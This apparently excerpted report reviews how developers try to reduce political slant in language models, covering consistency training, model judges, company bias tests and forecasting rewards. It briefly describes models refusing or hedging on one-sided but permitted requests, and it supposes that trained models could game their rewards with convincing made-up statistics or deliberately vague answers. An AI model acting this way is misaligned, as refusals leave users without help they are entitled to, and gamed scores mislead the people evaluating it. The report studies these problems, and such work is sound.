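Developers can also balance a corpus by repeating underrepresented text, without deleting anything. Tilde repeated text in smaller languages up to 2.5 times, and a developer could do the same with political text. Ceron and colleagues counted 1.77 left-leaning documents for every right-leaning one in OLMo 3's main pretraining corpus, so using each right-leaning document 1.77 times on average would equalize the two counts. Some left lean would probably remain, because their classifiers missed more left-leaning documents than right-leaning ones. Equal shares are also the wrong target on a question like the cause of global warming, and balancing doesn't remove a mistake that both sides make.

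### Rewriting the training text

In a post on 20 June 2025, Elon Musk said xAI would use its next Grok model to rewrite its training text and then retrain Grok on the result (Ngo, 2025, *Elon Musk says he is using his AI tool Grok*). The Decoder's *Elon Musk wants to rewrite "the entire corpus of human knowledge" with Grok* adds that he asked X users to contribute "divisive facts", by which he meant statements that are politically incorrect but true.

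Unlike filtering, rewriting can correct one false sentence on an otherwise useful page or supply a missing fact. But it can only correct errors that the rewriting model detects, and it can spread that model's own errors across the whole corpus. In the earlier example of the battle, the wrong dates were scattered, so a model could still work out the right one. After rewriting, every document will give the date the rewriting model chose, and if that date is wrong, a later model will have nothing to correct it with. Rewriting can therefore turn random errors into coherent ones, the kind that persisted in Krestnikov's experiments.

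The request for divisive facts could add a slant even if every fact is true, because people would choose facts based on whom they annoy. A fair test of the plan would compare a model trained on the original text with one trained on the rewritten text. xAI does not seem to have published such a comparison.

### Political consistency training

Most work on objectivity trains models to answer differently and doesn't change the corpus. In *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026) tried to remove a slant that is hard to see in any single answer, because each might look reasonable on its own. When they asked GPT-5.5 to criticise Christianity, it wrote a long list of harms. When they asked it to criticise Islam, it declined to make a blanket attack and offered to discuss particular doctrines or movements.

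The benchmark has 50 pairs of subjects, one associated with the left and one with the right, such as socialism and capitalism or Barack Obama and Ronald Reagan. The prompts call for arguments that each subject is good, bad, right or wrong. Each of these four requests has five wordings, which gives 20 prompts per subject and 1,000 matched pairs of answers for each model.

Model judges then produce two scores. For "sentiment consistency", which measures balanced framing, a judge reads both answers together and marks the difference in treatment as absent, slight or frequent. The judge uses a list of 38 techniques, such as hedging only the claims that help one side. For "helpfulness consistency", a judge reads each answer alone and marks it as unhelpful, partly helpful or helpful. Phan and colleagues average the marks and convert them to percentages.

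A model can score well on either framing or helpfulness and still give poor answers. If it answers every request with caveats and a survey of both sides, its framing will look balanced because it says so little. Claude 3 Opus had the best framing score of any commercial model tested, 48.6 percent, and the worst helpfulness score, 24.4 percent. A model that enthusiastically argues whatever it is told to argue will score high on helpfulness, but its answers will be slanted.

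Instructing a model to be neutral can improve its framing but make it less helpful. Harrison reports that users trusted models more when Westwood, Grimmer and Hall instructed the models to be neutral. But when Phan and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.7 Anthropic's published instructions on even-handedness, its framing score rose from 39.3 to 50.8 percent while its helpfulness fell from 64.3 to 52.4 percent.

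The helpfulness score doesn't measure the difference between how a model treats the two sides. A model that was perfectly helpful to the left and half as helpful to the right would score 75 percent, the same as one that gave both sides 75 percent. This matters less near the top of the scale, because at 95 percent the gap between the sides can't exceed 10 points.

Some defensible caution also lowers the score. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 90 percent when the prompt began "Argue that" and 39 percent when it began "Tell me how". A person might write a debating speech against capitalism but hesitate to say outright that capitalism is wrong.

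### How the training works

Phan and colleagues trained a Qwen model with 14 billion weights on about 1,000 prompts, using topics from Wikipedia's list of controversial issues. Half the prompts were one-sided requests such as "Tell me how bad [a position] is". The other half were open, in the form "Tell me about [a topic]". The reward for an answer y to a prompt x was

r(y|x) = r_help(h) for one-sided requests

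r(y|x) = r_bias(b) · r_aux(a) for open requests

For one-sided requests, h is a helpfulness score from 0 to 5. The reward ranges from −4 for a refusal to +2 for a direct and thoughtful answer.

For open requests, Gemini 3.1 Pro first wrote two sample answers on each topic. One set of instructions told it to act as a secret left-wing activist who seems neutral, and the other as a right-wing one. The judge, also Gemini, placed the new answer between these two "anchors" on a scale from 1 to 5, which gives b, and marked its usefulness from 0 to 2, which gives a. An answer at the midpoint earned the most:

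| Framing | Broken answer | Fence-sitting answer | Useful answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close to either anchor | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Slightly towards one anchor | 0 | 2 | 6 |
| Midway between the anchors | 0 | 4 | 12 |

Multiplying the two parts makes hedging a poor strategy. A perfectly balanced answer that avoids the question scores 4, less than a useful answer with a slight slant.

### Results of consistency training

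Training raised the Qwen model's framing score from 20.9 to 61.5 percent and its helpfulness from 51.6 to 95.1 percent. On average, it beat every leading model in the comparison on both scores:

| Model | Balanced framing | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B before training | 20.9% | 51.6% |
| Qwen3-14B after training | 61.5% | 95.1% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 47.4% | 87.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40.5% | 72.8% |
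| Claude Opus 4.7 | 39.3% | 64.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 38.0% | 76.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 33.2% | 78.8% |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 31.1% | 82.9% |
| Grok 4.3 | 25.2% | 71.5% |

This is a large improvement from very little training, but a score of 61.5 percent is still far from balanced. A model would score about that if the judge found a slight bias in 77 percent of the pairs and none in the rest. Some models' scores also depend heavily on how the request is worded. Grok 4.1 Fast's framing score ranged from 18 to 71 percent across the five wordings, and it beat the trained model on two of them.

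The training carried over to some quite different tasks. On Anthropic's test of even-handedness, the Qwen model's score rose from 82 to 98 percent. Another test used the model's choices between outcomes for different groups of people to calculate how many lives in one group it treated as equal to one life in another. Its valuations of other racial groups typically differed from its valuation of white people by a factor of about 38 before training and about 3 afterwards.

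A third test compared the model's preferences on American policy with those of politicians, on a scale where Bernie Sanders is at −11.4 and Donald Trump at +9.7. The model moved from −8.1 to −5.0, so its preferences were still closer to the Democrats'. Another language model simulated the politicians' preferences, so the scale is only as accurate as those simulations.

All of this work used one fairly small model, American and Western topics, and single answers rather than conversations. The training and the benchmark therefore don't cover a slant that appears only several messages after a user mentions their politics.

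### Judges with a slant of their own

Phan and colleagues trained with Gemini as the judge but used GPT-5.5 to score the results, so the model could not score well just by learning what Gemini rates highly. They repeated the scoring with three other judges, and the trained model had the highest average of the two scores every time. The ranking of the models held mainly at the top and bottom, although the paper describes it as preserved. Among the six leading models in this check, GPT-5.5 came first when it was the judge and fourth under each of the other three. The gaps were small enough for this to be chance, and Claude ranked itself last when it was the judge.

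Using a different judge model can't reveal a bias that all the judges share. The judges learned from much the same web text, and most of them lean left on American political questions. If they all place the centre a little too far left, consistency training will move a model to that point and every judge will rate it as balanced.

The anchors can cause the same problem. Suppose the left-wing sample answer sits at −2 on some true scale and the right-wing one at +4. The midpoint is +1, so the training would reward the model for leaning right. Phan and colleagues acknowledge that a model would inherit any such imbalance. Their audit found that 97.6 percent of Gemini's anchor pairs were usable. It checked whether the two answers leaned the intended way and were easy to tell apart, but not whether they leaned equally far. GPT-5.5 was a much worse source of anchors, since the answers in more than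 half of its pairs were hard to tell apart.

Phan and colleagues present the lack of human labels as a strength of their method. It makes the training easy to repeat, but it also means that the models determine where the political centre lies. The obvious way to check that placement is to show pairs of answers to Democrats and Republicans, as Westwood, Grimmer and Hall did.

### Equally wrong about both sides

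Even a perfect judge of balance would not be a judge of accuracy. Suppose that a left-wing government's job scheme cut unemployment by 0.5 percentage points and a right-wing government's tax cut raised growth by 0.5 points. A user requests evidence that each policy worked. The model writes two confident paragraphs of the same length and tone, names a study in each, and puts both effects at 2 points. If e is the amount by which an answer overstates its side's case, then

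imbalance = |e_left − e_right| = |1.5 − 1.5| = 0

average error = (|e_left| + |e_right|) / 2 = 1.5

A judge comparing the two answers would find no bias and could give both full marks for helpfulness. A second model describes the job scheme correctly but overstates the tax cut by 0.5 points. Although its average error is only 0.25 points, its imbalance is 0.5, so the first model would score better on a strict test of equal treatment.

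Consistency training might even encourage the first model's behaviour. In Phan and colleagues' benchmark, the instructions for the helpfulness judge tell it to give credit for named statistics, dates and court cases, but don't tell it to check them. A model trained with a reward like this could learn that convincing made-up details score as well as real ones. None of the tests on new tasks measured factual accuracy.

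The choice of pairs raises a similar difficulty. The benchmark matches Hasan Piker, a left-wing streamer, with Nick Fuentes, a white nationalist. Someone could reasonably think that accurate accounts of the two men should not be equally favourable. The same problem arises with any two claims when one has much better evidence.

### The companies' own tests

OpenAI and Anthropic both published tests of political bias in late 2025. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes about 500 prompts on 100 topics. Each topic has five versions, running from an emotionally charged liberal question through a neutral one to an emotionally charged conservative one. GPT-5 thinking, one of the models in the test, graded the answers from 0 (no bias) to 1, looking for five faults:

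- dismissing the user's viewpoint
- amplifying the user's political language
- giving political opinions as the model's own
- covering one side more than the other without being asked to
- refusing political questions without good reason

The older models, o3 and GPT-4o, had worst-case bias scores of 0.138 and 0.107, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30 percent lower. All the models did well on neutral questions and worse on charged ones, especially charged liberal ones. Even the reference answers that OpenAI wrote as examples of objectivity scored above zero.

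OpenAI also estimates that fewer than 0.01 percent of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. That total includes nonpolitical responses, such as recipes and computer code. If one response in a hundred were political, as many as 1 percent of political responses could show signs of bias. The test also excludes web search, so it would miss bias that comes from the sources a chatbot retrieves.

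Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) uses matched requests, much like the later consistency benchmark. Its 1,350 pairs cover 150 topics and include requests for essays, stories, jokes and analysis. Claude Sonnet 4.5, also one of the models tested, judged whether the two answers in each pair were similar in depth, engagement and strength of evidence. It separately recorded refusals and how often answers acknowledged the other side.

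Phan and colleagues ran the same test on newer models in 2026, which gives a rough update:

| Company | Anthropic's results, 2025 | Phan and colleagues' results, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro, 97% | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 91% |
| xAI | Grok 4, 96% | Grok 4.3, 53% |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.1, 95% | Claude Opus 4.7, 90% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5, 89% | GPT-5.5, 90% |

The two columns are not strictly comparable because the graders differed. System prompts can also affect scores, and Anthropic ran Claude and Grok with theirs but GPT-5 and Gemini without one. The change of grader alone probably doesn't explain Grok's fall, since the other companies' scores changed by 6 points or less. OpenAI's models show no steady improvement on the consistency benchmark either. The average of the two scores was 64.7 percent for GPT-5, 43.0 percent for GPT-5.2 and 57.2 percent for GPT-5.5.

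Anthropic says that since early 2024 it has used reinforcement learning to reward answers that fit written character traits. One trait is to answer so that "someone could neither identify me as being a conservative nor liberal". Anthropic calls the process experimental and gives no results for a model trained without these traits, so outsiders can't tell how much difference the traits make.

To check its grader, Anthropic compared Claude Sonnet 4.5's verdicts on even-handedness with GPT-5's. The two models agreed on 92 percent of pairs, while human graders in a similar exercise agreed on 85 percent. Anthropic concludes that models are more consistent graders than people. Anthropic may be right, but two graders who each pass 90 percent of pairs would agree on 82 percent by chance (0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82). Models trained on similar data may also agree because they make the same mistakes.

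Anthropic and OpenAI each wrote a test based on their own idea of a good answer and used their own model as the main grader. Phan and colleagues likewise trained their model for the qualities their own benchmark measures. The three sets of criteria conflict in places. Anthropic counts acknowledging the other side as a sign of balance, while Phan and colleagues' helpfulness judge lowers an answer's score if it dwells on the other side at length. OpenAI penalises a model for echoing a user's charged language. A company that trains towards its own test will probably improve its score, but the improvement will be more convincing if it also appears on someone else's test.

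Anthropic released its prompts and grading instructions, which allowed others to rerun the test. It also acknowledges that political bias has no agreed definition and that other measures could give quite different results.

### Rewards from events

One way to avoid depending on a judge's opinion is to reward a model for predicting events. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *Future-as-Label*, trained a Qwen model with 32 billion weights on 5,120 questions whose answers became known later. The model saw only news published before a cut-off date and gave a probability p that the event would happen. With y equal to 1 if it happened and 0 if it didn't, the reward was

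reward = y · log p + (1 − y) · log(1 − p)

This is the formula from the tax example in pretraining with the sign reversed, but the best probability now depends on what happens in the world rather than on how often writers say something. A model that learned a newspaper's confidence in its favourite candidate gets less reward when that candidate keeps losing.

On 293 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, the training improved the model's Brier score from 0.247 to 0.179. A Qwen model seven times as large scored 0.211. Calibration error, the gap between a model's stated probabilities and how often the events happen, fell by about half. Turtel and colleagues argue that a model judge can pass on its own biases because it only reinterprets information that the model it judges already had, whereas outcomes add new information. Their method still used a language model to read later news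 and decide what had happened, which is safe enough for election results but less so for questions that require interpretation, such as whether a ceasefire "held".

In October 2026, Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues extended the idea to a model that searches for its own evidence (*Do Your Own Research*). They trained another Qwen model, with 35 billion weights, on 2,113 questions from the betting site Polymarket, about 40 percent of them political. They hid the market price so that the model could not copy it. Calibration error fell by 31 percent, and the average number of search attempts per question fell from 3.8 to 2.25.

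Afifi and colleagues emphasise that the trained model beat Claude Opus 4.5, with a Brier score of 0.254 against 0.256, but answering 50 percent every time would have scored slightly better than either, at 0.25. The questions were hard because the researchers had excluded any that were nearly settled according to market odds. On the hardest ones, the market scored 0.232 and the trained model 0.274. The training improved the model's judgment of how much to trust its evidence more than its ability to predict outcomes.

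Other researchers have tried variations of training with rewards from real outcomes. An earlier paper by Turtel and others, *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025), helped establish the method, and *FutureWorld* (2026) describes a system in which models learn from live questions as the answers arrive. It is still unknown whether these rewards reduce political slant, because the scores combine all the questions and don't show whether the errors favour one party. The rewards also don't help with questions of value.

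### Training a model to ignore misleading cues

Reinforcement learning can also target a specific bias, such as models' tendency to follow claims about what most people think. In *Making Bias Non-Predictive*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) added statements such as "90% of people choose X" to multiple-choice questions with known answers. The statements pointed to the right answer only half the time, so the model gained nothing by following them. Training rewarded correct answers and penalized the model when it followed a statement to a wrong one.

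Wang and colleagues trained a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters on questions accompanied by a claimed majority answer. The claimed answer was right half the time, because a model that saw only wrong majorities could learn to contradict them automatically. When the claimed majority was wrong, the model's accuracy rose from 70.1 to 83.3 percent after training. The model also became better at resisting false appeals to authority, which the training had not included.

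A developer could apply the same design to politics by attributing factual claims to Democrats in half the examples and to Republicans in the other half, with each party right equally often. This would teach a model to ignore the party label when judging a claim. It would not remove a slant already in the model's weights that appears without a party label. The method also requires questions with known answers, so it only works for political facts.

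### Training against belief entrenchment

Many political arguments have no future event or known answer that could supply a training reward. He et al. suggest training on their measure of belief entrenchment, which needs neither, but they didn't try it. They propose judging success by whether forecasts improve along with the entrenchment score. The forecast requirement is essential because a model whose beliefs never changed would have a perfect entrenchment score.

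The measure has another weakness as a training target. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) corrects a statistical bias in the original slope, which arises when the judge measures the starting belief with some random error. If β is the true slope and λ is the share of the variation in measured starting beliefs that is real, the measured slope is

measured slope = (1 + β) · λ − 1

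With a true slope of 0.10 and a λ of 0.9, the result is 1.10 × 0.9 − 1 = −0.01, so a modest amount of noise hides the entrenchment. A model under training could therefore improve its score by stating its first opinion so vaguely that the judge misreads it. With the correction, that study found no entrenchment in its tasks, which involved choosing biochemical experiments. Models may entrench less when each round brings new laboratory results.

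Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) came closest to carrying out the proposal in *From Drift to Coherence*. They had models answer the same multiple-choice question many times in a row, adding each answer to the prompt, and found that the probabilities drifted over the first few answers. They then fine-tuned models with a penalty for this drift, based on the same martingale property that He and colleagues use. This reduced drift substantially without lowering accuracy. But the models received no new evidence between answers, and the questions were not political. The training also made the models more consistent with themselves, which does not guarantee that their answers are correct.

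*Failing to Falsify* (2026) comes closer to responsiveness. It gave models puzzles in which they had to discover a hidden rule by proposing tests, and measured how often they proposed only tests that fitted their current guess. Models that did this more often tended to solve fewer puzzles. Fine-tuning based on techniques psychologists use with people, such as considering the opposite, reduced the habit and raised the success rate. The trained models also got better at correcting their own mistakes in mathematics. A political version would have to reward a model for seeking the study most likely to prove it wrong, and someone would still have to judge whether it had looked hard enough.
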